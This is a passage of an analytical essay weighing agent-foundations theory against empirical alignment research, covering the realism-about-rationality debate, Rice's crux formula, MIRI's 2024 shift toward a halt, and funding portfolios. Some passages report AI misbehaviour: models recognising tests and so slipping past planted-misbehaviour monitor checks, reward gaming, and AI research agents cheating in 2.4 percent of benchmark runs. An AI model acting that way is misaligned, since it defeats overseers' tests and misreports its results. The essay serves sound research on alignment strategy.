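Developers could start on the forecasts with their next models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss can be used to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. A useful test would go further and assign probabilities to particular abilities before anyone runs the model. Developers could also test monitors with planted misbehaviour now, but models may recognise tests more often than developers think, which Anthropic lists among the limitations of its risk report. In that case, success would show only that monitors catch models that are not trying hard to avoid them.

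Research in unfamiliar fields comes closest to the thresholds that Soares left unspecified. METR's hard-to-check tasks could supply some of those thresholds. If Soares agreed beforehand that these tasks counted, he would have a reason to revise his view if models became clearly good at designing useful tests and judging philosophical arguments, then worked independently for a year or so without their alignment breaking down.

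Learning from mistakes requires a period in which AI can generalise far beyond its training but cannot yet take over. Gradualists expect that period to last for years. Soares described the AI that makes the sharp left turn as already threatening the whole world more or less by itself, which would leave little or no such period. If he is right, nobody will get decisive evidence before AI can take over, and people will have to decide how much theory to fund based on arguments.

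## Does the dispute turn on whether a theory of agency exists?

Even decisive evidence about capability jumps might not end the disagreement over agent theory. Theory-first researchers may value the theory because they think intelligence follows simple laws that someone can discover, and gradualists may value it less because they think intelligence doesn't follow such laws.

### Momentum or fitness?

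Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who later worked at OpenAI, offered this explanation in September 2018. He coined the phrase "realism about rationality", according to *Something like realism about rationality*, a set of notes on the debate that followed. The phrase describes a mindset in which intelligence is more like momentum than like biological fitness.

Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can state exact laws about it. Fitness is just as central to biology, but no biologist can write a simple equation that calculates an organism's fitness from its basic traits, because fitness depends on the whole organism and its environment. Someone who thinks intelligence is like momentum will find it natural to look for an ideal decision theory, while someone who thinks it is like fitness will expect useful generalisations but no compact theory.

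Ngo favoured the comparison with fitness because human minds and neural networks are both messy. He later restated the disagreement as being about how much people can learn from the limiting case of unlimited intelligence about the AIs they are worried about.

One reader added that algorithms tend to get more complicated as they get better. The obvious way to multiply two n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n³ steps. A method that takes about n^2.8 steps is harder to describe, and one that takes about n^2.4 is much harder. The most capable minds might likewise be the messiest to describe. Vanessa Kosoy replied that mathematicians can understand how hard the multiplication problem is even if the best method is ugly. She expects agent theory to resemble the theory of computational complexity, which helps programmers know what kind of method to look for, though it doesn't give them the best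 practical one.

Ngo answered that the equivalent facts about evolution, such as that sexual reproduction helps species adapt faster, do not help anyone build a better bird. Kosoy offered cryptography as a counterexample. In the 1960s it would have seemed sensible to call encryption too messy for theory, but cryptographers now trace the security of many protocols to a few shared conjectures.

Neither side can settle the dispute by pointing to past successes. A critic of *Agent foundations* objected that computation, the essay's model for agent theory, may be a rare case of an intuitive idea with a neat formal definition, since people remember the mathematics that proved useful and forget the rest. Another reader replied that most experiments also produce nothing useful, and that a few ideas from pure thought, such as Turing machines and information theory, account for a large share of scientific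 progress.

The argument has since come up again over "bounded" agents, meaning agents with limited time and memory. *We are confused about agency* compares agency to biological life, which has some general principles but also many different mechanisms. Its author sees no reason to expect an elegant theory of bounded agents. One reader objected that a good theory of them should turn into the existing theory of ideal agents as those limits are relaxed. The author replied that this shows what such a theory would have to look like, but not that one exists.

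Ngo now endorses something very close to the realism he once criticised. He is looking for a mathematical theory that would describe agents at every scale, from the parts of a single mind to whole countries.

### Demski's reply

Abram Demski, then at MIRI, said that realism about rationality was not his crux. He leaned towards comparing rationality with fitness, but he didn't think this made theory less worth having. Biologists still treat fitness as an important subject, and the theory of evolution explained similarities among animals that had been puzzling. Demski wanted something comparable for agents. He suspected that his view of MIRI's research would not change much if he became a strong anti-realist.

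Rohin Shah then listed three claims that he thought a supporter of this research had to accept: people can learn more about ideal agents, this would help them build AI that they understand better, and it would happen in time to affect real systems. Shah accepted the first claim, partly accepted the second and rejected the third. Demski was also pessimistic about the third, but he was even more pessimistic about aligning AI without such a theory, so he worked on the assumption that one would arrive in time.

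Demski and Shah therefore roughly agreed about the timing of the theory, and their disagreement was partly about what would happen without it. Realism mattered more to Shah, who said that believing it would bring him closer to accepting MIRI's case. So the same belief can be close to a crux for a critic of agent theory but make little difference to a supporter.

### What an imprecise theory can support

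Shah's main objection was that a theory no more exact than the theory of fitness would be of little use for building AI. Engineers build complicated things in levels of abstraction, each of which lets them ignore the details of the level below. A programmer who writes "x + y" in Python can ignore how the computer adds numbers, but one who writes it in C has to remember that a large sum may overflow the space available for it. Each detail that can't be ignored makes the next level harder to build. Engineers could stack enough levels on top of logic gates to make a search engine only because each level left so few of these details to deal with.

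In Shah's view, an imprecise theory supports only things one level above it. For example, evolutionary theory explains why the overuse of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria, but this follows almost directly from the theory. AGI is further away, because researchers would have to use agent theory to change machine learning and then use machine learning to build AGI. *Something like realism about rationality* reduces the argument to three premises:

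1. It is very hard to use an imprecise theory to build things two or more levels above it.
2. Real AGI is two or more levels above mathematical theories of agents.
3. Those theories will always be imprecise.

Shah said he held these views with weak confidence. The notes include a guess that Demski would deny the third premise, and that Soares and Yudkowsky would deny the first.

Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that engineers can build on an imperfect level if they allow for its errors, as when a computer keeps working after some transistors fail. David Manheim similarly argued that precise theories are valuable because people can work out how much they lose by simplifying. Economists know that the assumption of perfect rationality is false, but they can begin to estimate how wrong it is, which they cannot do with more realistic accounts of behaviour.

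Requiring error estimates tight enough to be useful is more reasonable than requiring exactness, but agent theory may not meet that standard either. Shah doubted that it would, since theories of deep learning had mostly failed to provide such estimates.

Shah also made an exception for conceptual work that is directly about AI. His example was clearing up the confusion behind the claim that people could simply unplug a dangerous AI. Such work is only one level away from the systems people build, so it does not have to be precise. His objection therefore applies mainly to theory that is several levels away from those systems.

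### Rice's map

By 2020 the critics and supporters of HRAD were often arguing about different things. Issa Rice (2020), in *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*, separated three arguments for making it the top priority:

- Clarification: researchers become less confused about how agents reason, which helps developers predict, notice and fix problems. They do not need a precise theory.
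- Building: researchers find a theory precise enough to build an agent from the ground up, so that its designers understand how it reasons.
- Prediction: researchers find a theory that lets them work out roughly what any agent will do, including a neural network whose workings nobody understands.

The building case requires people to understand at least one advanced AI. The prediction case is much more ambitious, because it requires them to be able to understand every AI. Rice combined the three into one formula:

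A and (B or (C and D) or E)

| Letter | Claim | Who has doubted it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Safety work on machine learning is unpromising | Gradualists |
| B | Even an imprecise theory of rationality helps to align AGI | Shah |
| C | People can find a precise theory of rationality | Shah, Christiano |
| D | People can use that precise theory to help align AGI | Dewey |
| E | People can find a precise theory that predicts any agent | Bensinger, Kosoy |

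A supporter needs A and just one of the three routes inside the brackets: B, C with D, or E. An opponent must reject either A or all three routes. Rice noted that settling A through D may not be enough to settle the dispute. If A and C are true but B and D are false, the outcome depends on E.

John Wentworth is working towards E and considers the problem directly solvable. In a passage quoted by Rice and Manheim, he describes predictions like those of statistical mechanics. Quantum mechanics determines how a gas behaves, but in practice physicists need statistical mechanics to predict much of interest about it. Bensinger doubted that anyone could have such a theory while AGI was still new. Kosoy thought E too ambitious because of Rice's theorem, named after the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice, which implies that no general procedure can tell for every program whether it has a given kind of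 behaviour. She thought researchers would need at least some limits on the agent's design.

The formula has gaps. Ngo accepted B in 2020 but wanted researchers to reach an imprecise theory through cognitive science more than through mathematics and logic. If he had also accepted A, he would have counted under the formula as a supporter of research he wasn't excited about. E also has no counterpart to D, although Rice and Manheim acknowledge that someone could doubt whether a predictive theory would be enough to help. And a theory that arrived after AGI would satisfy both C and E but be too late to help align it.

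### Where jumps come in

Beliefs about jumps and iteration mainly affect A, which becomes much more plausible if developers cannot rely on correcting their methods on weaker systems first. B to E are about the theory itself, and people can hold almost any view of them without deciding how suddenly AI will improve. In the n × f × u model, A is about n, and B to E are about f and u.

Shah drew the same distinction. He said that if people had to get everything right before a discontinuity, approaches other than MIRI's would look worse, because researchers could not gather as much evidence. A jump would therefore move him towards A, but he still would not be convinced that MIRI's theoretical approach was the right one.

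People can also accept A without expecting a jump. One reason Rice attributes to HRAD's supporters is that iterated amplification, which tries to build trustworthy reasoning from many small steps, does not break thinking into small enough parts. That could be true even if AI improves slowly.

The lettered claims also affect one another. If capable minds converge on lawful reasoning, a jump that brought AI much closer to it would make D more likely. Slow progress makes A less likely but leaves more time to find the theory, so people may need the theory least when they have the best chance of finishing it.

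### Four people

Suppose two people expect a jump and put the probability of A at 90 percent, while two others do not expect one and put it at 20 percent. In each pair, one person thinks the chance that a useful theory exists, meaning that at least one of the three routes works, is 50 percent, and the other thinks it is 5 percent. These numbers are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the two questions are independent.

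| Person | A | Useful theory exists | Whole formula | Likely priority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expects a jump, believes in theory | 90% | 50% | 45% | Agent theory |
| Expects a jump, doubts theory | 90% | 5% | 4.5% | Halting or slowing AI development |
| Expects no jump, believes in theory | 20% | 50% | 10% | Empirical alignment, with some theory |
| Expects no jump, doubts theory | 20% | 5% | 1% | Empirical alignment |

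With these numbers, belief in a useful theory makes a tenfold difference and belief in a jump makes a 4.5-fold difference. With other numbers, belief in a jump could matter more. Neither belief alone accounts for the 45-fold gap between the first person and the last.

The person who expects a jump but doubts theory fits neither of Rice's two camps. The opponents of HRAD, as Rice describes them, consider other technical research significantly more promising, but this person expects that research to fail too. If nobody has a technical method that will work, the obvious response is not to build the dangerous system. Stronger evidence for a jump would therefore increase this person's support for a halt but hardly increase their interest in agent theory.

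Someone who does believe in a theory of agency may also want a halt, but for a different reason. *We are confused about agency* says that people usually offer its title phrase as an argument for delaying AI until researchers have done certain mathematics. Kosoy thinks a sane civilisation would wait to build AGI until it had a mathematical definition of alignment, a practical algorithm, and either a proof that the algorithm met the definition or evidence as solid as cryptographers have for their codes. Finishing the theory would give her a reason to end the halt, while someone who doubts that the theory exists would need another reason.

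Someone who believes in a theory of agency but expects no capability jump can value agent theory without making it the priority, because they expect empirical methods to improve anyway. In this weaker position, which Rice deliberately left out of the formula, HRAD adds value but is not necessarily the most important work.

In his exchange with Demski, Shah thought they disagreed mainly about whether theory would help people build AI that they understood better, and also about how badly things would go by default. He proposed that their crux was whether there is a theory of rationality precise enough to support several levels of abstraction, and Demski agreed. Shah had at first also described whether there is anything like a theory of evolution for agents as a crux, but then withdrew the word. He said that changing his mind about that would be a significant update, but would not by itself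 make him rate extra work at MIRI above the alternatives.

### Does theory have to do the whole job?

A reader of *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* objected that Rice's three cases treat HRAD as the only requirement for aligned AGI, when it might be one of several. The reader suggested working backwards from the smallest amount of research that would make alignment possible, beyond what the mainstream AI community will finish by the time it builds AGI. In the reader's view, people should ask which problems they can start on today are most likely to be part of that further research. Among those, they should prefer problems that would help with the rest of it and would do little to speed up AGI.

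On this view, HRAD could be an overwhelming priority even if nobody ever used it to build an agent from scratch. D is consistent with this, because it requires only that a theory *help* to align AGI. The problem is A, because machine-learning safety could be promising, even essential, and still leave something out. A would then be false, and so would the whole formula, even though agent theory might be what was missing. A better version of A would be that machine-learning safety is unlikely to be *enough*.

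Kosoy's fallback plan shows how the two kinds of research could work together. Researchers would design a provably aligned algorithm that was too slow to use, and a practical one modelled on it. They would rely on experiments and informal arguments to show that the practical algorithm was about as well aligned. Machine learning already has a similar pair. Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error, provably finds the best strategy eventually, and deep Q-learning adapts it to neural networks without that guarantee.

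With A revised in this way, the case for theory no longer depends on empirical alignment failing. Someone who expects no jump could accept it, as long as they thought empirical work would leave a gap. But its supporters would have to identify the gap and explain why agent theory is likely to fill it. This is why Shah was more optimistic about Kosoy's plans than about HRAD. Her plans are directly about the AI people will eventually build, while he thought HRAD relied on the hope that a better understanding of reasoning would prove useful later.

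## Can alignment look too hard for theory to help?

The arguments for agent theory are mostly arguments that other methods will fail, but people who become more convinced of that don't always become keener on theory. MIRI grew more pessimistic about AI after 2020 and in 2024 parted with its agent foundations team. The same pattern can occur in the invented three-world example, where the extreme pessimist values theory least. Whether pessimists should give up on theory depends on what they are pessimistic about.

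### Four kinds of pessimism

Someone who expects alignment to fail may think the problem is too hard, too little time is left, developers will ignore a solution, or governments and companies will not cooperate. These beliefs affect different parts of the n × f × u model.

| Pessimism about | Typical belief | Effect in the model | Value of theory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical difficulty | Today's methods will fail on much stronger AIs | Raises n, but lowers f if the theory is hard too | Rises, then falls |
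| Time | Dangerous AI will arrive before the theory does | Lowers f | Falls |
| Adoption | Developers will use whatever is easiest | Lowers u | Falls |
| Political coordination | Nobody will halt the race | Lowers f, and u if some developers ignore the theory | Falls, but may still beat working for a halt |

Pessimism about alignment supports work on agent theory only if the pessimism is technical and mainly about other methods. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares calls it "flatly false" that he is pessimistic because alignment is extraordinarily hard on a purely technical level. He mainly blames the shortage of people working on the hard parts, which more researchers could fix. Someone who thinks the theory is beyond human ability would expect more researchers to help much less.

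Pessimism about a political halt to AI development can count against working on theory or in favor of it. Without a halt, theorists have less time, which lowers the value of their work. But someone who has given up on a halt may turn to technical research because nothing else is left. That was roughly MIRI's position until 2023. It saw little technical progress, but it had much more hope in a technical solution than in an international agreement because it thought an agreement would be so difficult to reach.

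### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI made agent foundations its main focus in 2013. In 2017 it moved its main effort to new research directions that involved much more engineering, and in December 2020 Soares wrote that this push had "largely failed". His verdict did not cover the agent foundations team, which stayed the same size over the next two years, though MIRI made no effort to expand it. Rob Bensinger explained in 2022 that MIRI's leaders thought their research was producing results, but too slowly for the time they expected to have.

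In January 2024 MIRI announced a new strategy. It thought the alignment field was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and its first objective was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Public communication would support that objective, and research would probably have a lower priority than either. MIRI considered these political efforts "very unlikely to save us", but thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to succeed.

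GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they expected. In an autumn 2023 poll, most of its researchers estimated when AGI would arrive, and the median estimate was nine years away. Politicians and the public had also taken the danger more seriously than MIRI had predicted. In the model, these changes lowered f and improved an alternative to theory. MIRI already thought other methods would almost certainly fail, so n had little room to rise.

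That June MIRI announced that the agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave and continue their work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had grown more pessimistic that such work would produce significant results "within the relevant timeframes". MIRI had considered giving the team a new focus, or sponsoring it as a separate group with its own funding. It praised the team's work, and Bensinger said he was glad on balance that the research existed. Lack of money does not explain the decision, since in December 2024 MIRI (2024) expected to end the year with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years. It repeated that alignment research, including its own, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

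In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote that he would mostly continue working on agent foundations, as several people inside and outside MIRI had advised. His main question is when an agent that can modify itself will preserve particular properties, such as those that keep it safe. This is a form of Vingean reflection, which he also describes as the question of when one intelligence can trust another. An answer might show when an AI would build safe successors and when people would be justified in trusting the AI.

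MIRI's decision shows that some of the people who knew this research best no longer believed it would help in time, but it is weaker evidence that they were right. Lisa Thiergart, then at MIRI, dissented in the strategy document. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and suggested using its experience in agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks for safety standards.

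One reader of the strategy thought people might solve alignment within ten years, or at least become much less confused about it. By this reader's count, only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches, and many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the medium they thought carried light waves, before Einstein's special relativity made it unnecessary. A field that looks stuck may only need a different concept. This is a good reply to extrapolating from MIRI's slow decade, but people remember Einstein because such leaps are rare. The example is a reason to be less certain about f, but it doesn't show that f is high.

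Another reader had argued with MIRI since 2011, when it seemed overconfident that it could solve alignment quickly. The reader suspected that MIRI was now overconfident about how hard alignment is. They still put the chance of losing most of the future's value through misalignment at about 50 percent, and thought that was more than enough to justify something like a pause. So people can support a pause without thinking theory is hopeless.

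### Planning for convenient worlds

Yudkowsky stated the bleakest version of MIRI's outlook on 1 April 2022. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment and that people should instead try to help it "die with dignity". Bensinger later explained that the post's title was partly an April Fool's joke, but that the pessimism was sincere and MIRI had not given up. Not everyone at MIRI agreed with Yudkowsky. In a survey Bensinger ran about a year before the post, five researchers there gave estimates of the chance of catastrophe that ranged from 66 to 98 percent.

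Yudkowsky measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival. If p is the probability that humanity survives, then

dignity = log₂(p / (1 − p))

and any project that doubles the odds adds one unit. Raising the chance of survival from 50 to 67 percent doubles the odds, and so, almost exactly, does raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. The first change adds about 170 times as much probability as the second. By Yudkowsky's measure, then, theory could be as valuable in a nearly hopeless world as in an even one, as long as it still doubled the odds. But he also wrote that he had worked hardest when survival looked about 50 percent likely, because effort changes the probability most there. The n × f × u model counts only that change in probability.

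Yudkowsky warns pessimists against assuming that theory can arrive in time just because everyone is dead otherwise. People rarely stop at one convenient assumption, because they find a reason to make another each time they get bad news. Someone might assume that a theory exists, that researchers will finish it in time and that developers will adopt it. If each assumption has an independent one in five chance of being true, that person is planning for a world with a probability of 0.8 percent. Yudkowsky wrote that if such a bet were ever justified, a person could make only one in a lifetime. He expected that in any surviving world, people would have kept planning for the situation they believed they were in, and so would have been ready to use unexpected good luck.

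The warning applies to Demski when he works as if the theory will arrive in time, though this is a single assumption and he makes it openly. It does not apply to someone who gives the theory a 2 percent chance, uses that estimate when deciding what to work on, and still thinks the theory is the best use of their time. MIRI defends its campaign for a halt similarly, as an unlikely plan that is better than the others.

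*Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts Yudkowsky's pessimism for the sake of argument but objects that his framing is demotivating. In card games, an out is a card that would still let a losing player win, and playing to one's outs means choosing moves that win if that card is drawn. Agent theory could be an out for a pessimist. But a player who forgets how unlikely the card is will give up better chances of winning, which is the mistake Yudkowsky describes.

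### Would developers use the theory?

In 2024 Ryan Kidd, who helps run the alignment training programme MATS, gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, an organisation that brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety. He said PIBBSS mainly supported basic research, some of which was unlikely to succeed but might be critical if sharp left turns or intelligence explosions were more likely than he expected. It might also matter if AGI took longer to arrive, or if people could not build what he called an "alignment MVP", an AI just good enough to take over alignment research. Kidd thought the broader mix of research at MATS was a better overall strategy, but that basic research needed the money more because large funders had moved away from it.

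One commenter doubted that agent foundations research would pay off even if alignment turned out to be harder than Kidd expected. The commenter argued that all the prominent approaches rely on a slow takeoff because it would make alignment much easier, and that researchers have mostly stopped trying to find out how fast takeoff will be. On this view, developers will go ahead with the easier methods whatever agent foundations produces. People will probably be fine without the theory if takeoff is slow, and if it is fast, they will die without having used it.

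In the model, n is low if takeoff is slow and u is close to zero if it is fast, so theory adds little value either way. Suppose that in the sharp but solvable world of the invented example, the chance that developers use the theory and it suffices is 5 percent instead of 50. The theory-first researcher's total then falls from 0.064 to about 0.008, slightly less than the extreme pessimist's.

The commenter allowed two exceptions, and thought both unlikely:

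- Research on how to recognise a fast takeoff before it does its damage produces evidence strong enough to bring about a pause, or to make the leading companies drop plans that rely on a slow one.
- Agent foundations produces a method so good that it beats the easier methods even in a slow takeoff, and companies switch to it for that reason.

The first exception means that theory may depend on other people's research into warning signs. The second is hard for a theory to meet, but theorists can do something about it. Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS and had recently stepped down as its leader, said in the same discussion that she was not entirely satisfied with its research from the first two years. She had seen intriguing theories come to nothing because nobody was forced to connect them to real systems. PIBBSS now wanted ambitious theory that made testable predictions and could inform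 design. A theory like that is also easier for a company to adopt.

The dilemma overlooks a possible middle case, in which takeoff is fast enough to break some of the easier methods but slow enough for developers to notice and look for others. A theory that already existed could then be very useful. But the commenter is right that a finished theory is not enough. Companies have to choose their methods before they know how fast takeoff will be, and competition gives them a strong reason to bet on the cheap ones.

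### Should theory wait for a pause?

Kidd replied that he cared less about the speed of takeoff than about sharp left turns and the time left before AGI. He was not sure what research would help most if takeoff were fast. He thought agent foundations would be most useful if a long lull in AI progress gave people time for highly reliable agent design, or if people built alignment MVPs, imposed a moratorium on superintelligence and set those AIs to work on aligning it. In the second case, existing theory would give the AIs something to build on and help their human overseers judge the results.

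The commenter thought people should put off projects that are slow to produce results until they know they have enough time, especially while the decisive period still seems likely to come soon. The commenter found Kidd's second situation more convincing and called it the best argument for agent foundations they knew of at the time. Its strength would depend on whether the remaining work needs new concepts or just a lot of labour with existing ones, and on how quickly people lose the ability to oversee an AI whose ideas go beyond their own.

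Ten theorists working for five years before a pause would do 50 researcher-years of work, which 500 people could match in about five weeks once the pause had started. Waiting therefore loses almost no progress if the work consists of many separate tasks, but if each idea depends on the one before it, hiring 500 people will not make up for five lost years. Somebody also has to train the 500, and if the field shuts down before the pause, there may be nobody left to do it.

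MIRI faced the same question when it let its theorists go. One reader said that a pause is useful because it gives people time to do something, and asked why an organisation campaigning for one would not sponsor research on the problems people would then have to solve. Another argued that the value of a delay is its length multiplied by the rate of progress on alignment, so a year's delay without useful research achieves little. Bensinger answered that MIRI still sponsored some alignment work and was open to research that would be valuable only if a pause happened. But its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular. A long pause would have given the field more time, so lack of time was not their only objection.

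Soares and Yudkowsky wanted to use a pause differently. According to a footnote in MIRI's strategy, both believe people should not attempt technical alignment at their current level of intelligence, and would rather enhance human minds first and let smarter people solve it. This is in tension with Soares's 2022 statement that alignment is the kind of scientific problem humanity has mastered before. If he now thinks the research is too hard for ordinary humans, he has gone from doubting that there will be enough effort and time to doubting that people have the ability, which gives much less reason to recruit theorists today. Even so, the reader who raised the question thought the enhanced researchers should inherit as much earlier work as possible.

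A halt also needs a way to end. MIRI wants it to last until people's understanding, and their justified confidence in that understanding, have changed drastically, but concedes that regulators may find it hard to tell when that has happened. Agent theory could help them decide by providing conditions an AI must meet before anyone may build it. That is useful even if the theory contributes nothing to the AI's design, but it becomes urgent only if governments agree to a halt.

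### Can AI finish the theory in time?

In 2026 AI systems proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics. Agent theory is largely mathematical, so its supporters have a new reason to think they could finish in time. If AI can settle in weeks problems that had been open for decades, a forecast of the theory's progress based on MIRI's progress before 2022 may be far too low.

But a conjecture is already a precise statement, and much of agent theory isn't that precise yet. Alex Zhu distinguished turning a vague idea into a formal one from proving theorems about the result. Demski, for instance, needs a definition of trust between two intelligences before anyone can prove when it holds. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes the same distinction in ordinary mathematics. He knew one of his theorems was true as soon as he thought of it, and it was straightforward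 to state and prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding the concepts that made it easy to express.

It is hard even to check that a formal version means the same as the original. According to slides from Topos Institute (2026), AI made amazing progress in 2025 at turning human mathematics into a form that computers can check, but making sure the meaning is preserved is the first of four remaining challenges to doing this on a large scale. Mathematicians at least start from a careful written argument, while a theorist who wants to formalise "goal" or "correction" starts from an intuition that other theorists may not share.

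Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, call a task "crisp" if experts can reliably agree on whether an answer is right, as with proving a theorem. They call other tasks "fuzzy", such as deciding what a result implies about the safety of a real AI. On the worst of these, human judgement is systematically wrong. They too mention the ether, but draw a less hopeful lesson from it. Experiments helped physicists correct their mistake, but alignment researchers may not discover theirs until someone has deployed a dangerous AI.

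The same paper describes ten hypothetical studies that each suggest an AI is safe but share one unnoticed assumption. Anyone who treats the studies as independent will be far too confident. Agent theory is open to this error because an AI could prove a hundred correct theorems from one bad definition of an agent, and they would all mislead people in the same way.

The experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which AI agents outdid human researchers at reducing known alignment failures, shows how much depends on having a measure of success. Giving the agents a human researcher's idea to start from did not improve their results, so a shortage of human ideas was not holding them back on these problems. But people had already chosen the benchmarks, and even then 2.4 percent of the 1,601 runs involved cheating, such as resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. The researchers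 could detect and exclude those runs because they had written down the rules in advance, whereas nobody has comparable rules for judging whether a definition of agency is good.

AI could still speed up the vague part indirectly. Theorists often discover that a definition is bad by working out its consequences, as with the agent that proves it should take the $5 instead of the $10. If AI can derive those consequences in an afternoon, people can discard bad definitions much faster. Whatever AI cannot do limits the gain. Soares thought that research at its old pace would need about a century. If proofs were half of that work and AI did them instantly, about 50 years would remain. To finish in ten years, AI would also have to make the other half five times as fast.

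More people could also help. A participant in the 2026 discussion *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* recalls that around 2012 to 2014 MIRI said alignment was more a mathematics problem than a programming one, and tried to divide it into pieces for mathematicians. The participant thinks someone should now list the problems that are still open and still matter, in terms mathematicians can understand. With AI taking over the proofs, mathematicians may have more time for such problems. But someone would have to draw up the list first, and that is itself the vague kind of work.

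Faster mathematics does not help theorists if dangerous AI also arrives sooner. The abilities that let AI prove theorems also help companies build the next model, and it is much easier for companies to measure whether a model has improved than for theorists to tell whether a definition is right. Without a pause, AI may therefore reduce the time theorists have by more than it reduces the time they need. Kidd's second situation avoids this because the AIs would keep working on the theory while people held back the systems the theory is meant for.

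## Is theory a good hedge for someone unsure?

Few funders are as sure of the future as the three people in the invented example. A funder who thinks either the gradualists or the theory-first researchers could be right might fund some of each kind of research, hoping that part of it will be useful either way.

Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, argued that different teams should work under different assumptions because nobody knows what design or goals advanced AI will have. Some of the work would turn out to be useless, but the field would be more likely to have research that fits the AI that gets built. On this argument, a line of research is worthwhile if it covers a reasonable assumption that others neglect. Her example was MIRI, whose research was controversial but relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring.

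The value of agent theory depends most on how closely future AI will resemble present AI. If the algorithms are similar, future systems will share safety problems that researchers can study now. For example, a future system that learns from rewards will probably find even cleverer ways to collect them without doing the intended task. Researchers who don't assume this similarity have more reason to derive safety properties from first principles. Krakovna added that experiments on current AI might teach general lessons even if later AI differed.

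The portfolio argument favors working on whatever others neglect, which isn't necessarily theory. In 2017 Krakovna thought research on reward gaming was too abstract and needed more experiments, while research on harmful side effects needed a formal definition of a side effect. She also wanted more work on AIs made of many separate parts, whereas MIRI studied a single unified agent. The Alignment Project, an international fund of more than £15 million, applied the same principle by choosing areas it thought the AI safety community underrated.

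### Diminishing returns

Splitting money between fields makes sense when the first million in a field does more than the tenth. Uncertainty alone is not a reason to split. If each extra million in a field did as much as the last, a funder who wanted the best overall chance of survival would spend everything on whichever research was worth more on average.

In the invented example, the gradualist valued a block of spending at 0.04 if it went to empirical alignment and 0.022 if it went to theory. The theory-first researcher's values were 0.005 and 0.064. Someone who thinks each of them is equally likely to be right would average the figures, giving about 0.023 for empirical work and 0.043 for theory. Now suppose that each further block in the same field is worth half as much as the one before. The three people would then spend five blocks in this order:

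| Person | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradualist | Empirical (0.040) | Theory (0.022) | Empirical (0.020) | Theory (0.011) | Empirical (0.010) |
| Undecided funder | Theory (0.043) | Empirical (0.023) | Theory (0.022) | Empirical (0.011) | Theory (0.011) |
| Theory-first researcher | Theory (0.064) | Theory (0.032) | Theory (0.016) | Theory (0.008) | Empirical (0.005) |

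The gradualist would spend two blocks in five on theory, although they think the world in which theory matters most is unlikely. The table assumes that both fields start from nothing, but hundreds of people already work on empirical alignment. Its next block may therefore be worth much less than its first, and the gradualist might well spend the next block on theory.

But returns may not diminish from the start. Theorists might achieve nothing until there are enough of them to build on each other's ideas. In that case a small hedge is wasted, and the funder has to choose between a large one and none.

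A researcher cannot divide a career as easily as a funder can divide a budget, but the field can diversify if people choose different specialities. One researcher who studies how to align brain-like AI cited neglect and relative probability as reasons for choosing that work, without claiming that such AI was the most likely kind. Someone could choose agent theory for similar reasons, especially if they would be better at it than at running experiments.

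### Finding out which world we are in

Research can also tell a funder where to spend the next block. Suppose the undecided funder has only one block. Without more information they would spend it on theory, for a value of 0.043. If they could first learn which of the three worlds they were in, they would choose empirical work in the gradual world and theory in the other two. The expected value would then be

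0.45 × 0.05 + 0.425 × 0.09 + 0.125 × 0.002 ≈ 0.061

The information would therefore be worth up to 0.018, almost as much as the first block of empirical work. No real study could be this conclusive, but even a partial answer would help.

Much of this information has to come from experiments, such as planting misbehaviour in models and measuring how long it takes to find. Some empirical work is therefore valuable even to a funder who puts theory first. Theory can also contribute, such as by proving that a popular method cannot work under realistic assumptions. A funder can also learn about a theory's prospects by supporting the theorists for a while, which is why Dewey wanted HRAD to continue on a modest scale.

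Information is useful only if the funder can still act on it. A theory may take longer to develop than any warning allows, so keeping a small group working preserves the option of expanding later.

### A model of competing research agendas

Rice's map of the HRAD debate came out of a larger project that tried to put such comparisons into one model. The 2021 part on research agendas includes three ways to avoid a misaligned AI: people never build advanced AI, they correct its alignment as they go, or they work out beforehand how to align it. An agenda aimed at the third has to meet its own set of conditions.

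Iterated amplification depends on a fairly detailed set of conditions. The research has to finish before advanced AI arrives, though a clear warning might bring in more people and speed it up. The resulting AI has to be affordable to train, competitive to run and able to reach any level of ability. Its training objective must be one that only a well-intentioned AI could satisfy perfectly.

The model treats HRAD much more simply, covering only whether the theory is possible, how hard it is, and whether researchers can finish in time. These questions are nearly all about f in the n × f × u model. This part of the model has no equivalent of the cost and competitiveness conditions for amplification, so a direct comparison would make HRAD look better than it should. The modellers had hoped to include Rice's fuller map, but the discussion of it reached no consensus. They also had trouble representing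 partial success and how one agenda might help another, both of which matter a great deal to someone assembling a portfolio.

Their list of questions for researchers may be more useful than the model. They wanted each group to explain what success would look like, what it assumes about future AI, how long the work will take with and without more money, and what a half-finished result would be good for. In their hypothetical example, an agenda has a 5 percent chance of producing a workable procedure within five years and a 10 percent chance within 20 years. Additional resources raise those chances to 20 and 30 percent. A funder needs to know these increases, of 15 and 20 percentage points, more than the overall chance of success.

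### When a hedge fails to pay

Theory is a useful hedge only if people would use its results in the scenario it is meant for. Kidd's grant for basic research faced the objection that developers racing through a fast takeoff would ignore the theory. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* makes the related point, about safety research in general, that by the time AI poses a substantial risk of catastrophe, it will already have radically transformed the world. A theory written for today's laboratories might not suit laboratories where AIs do most of the research.

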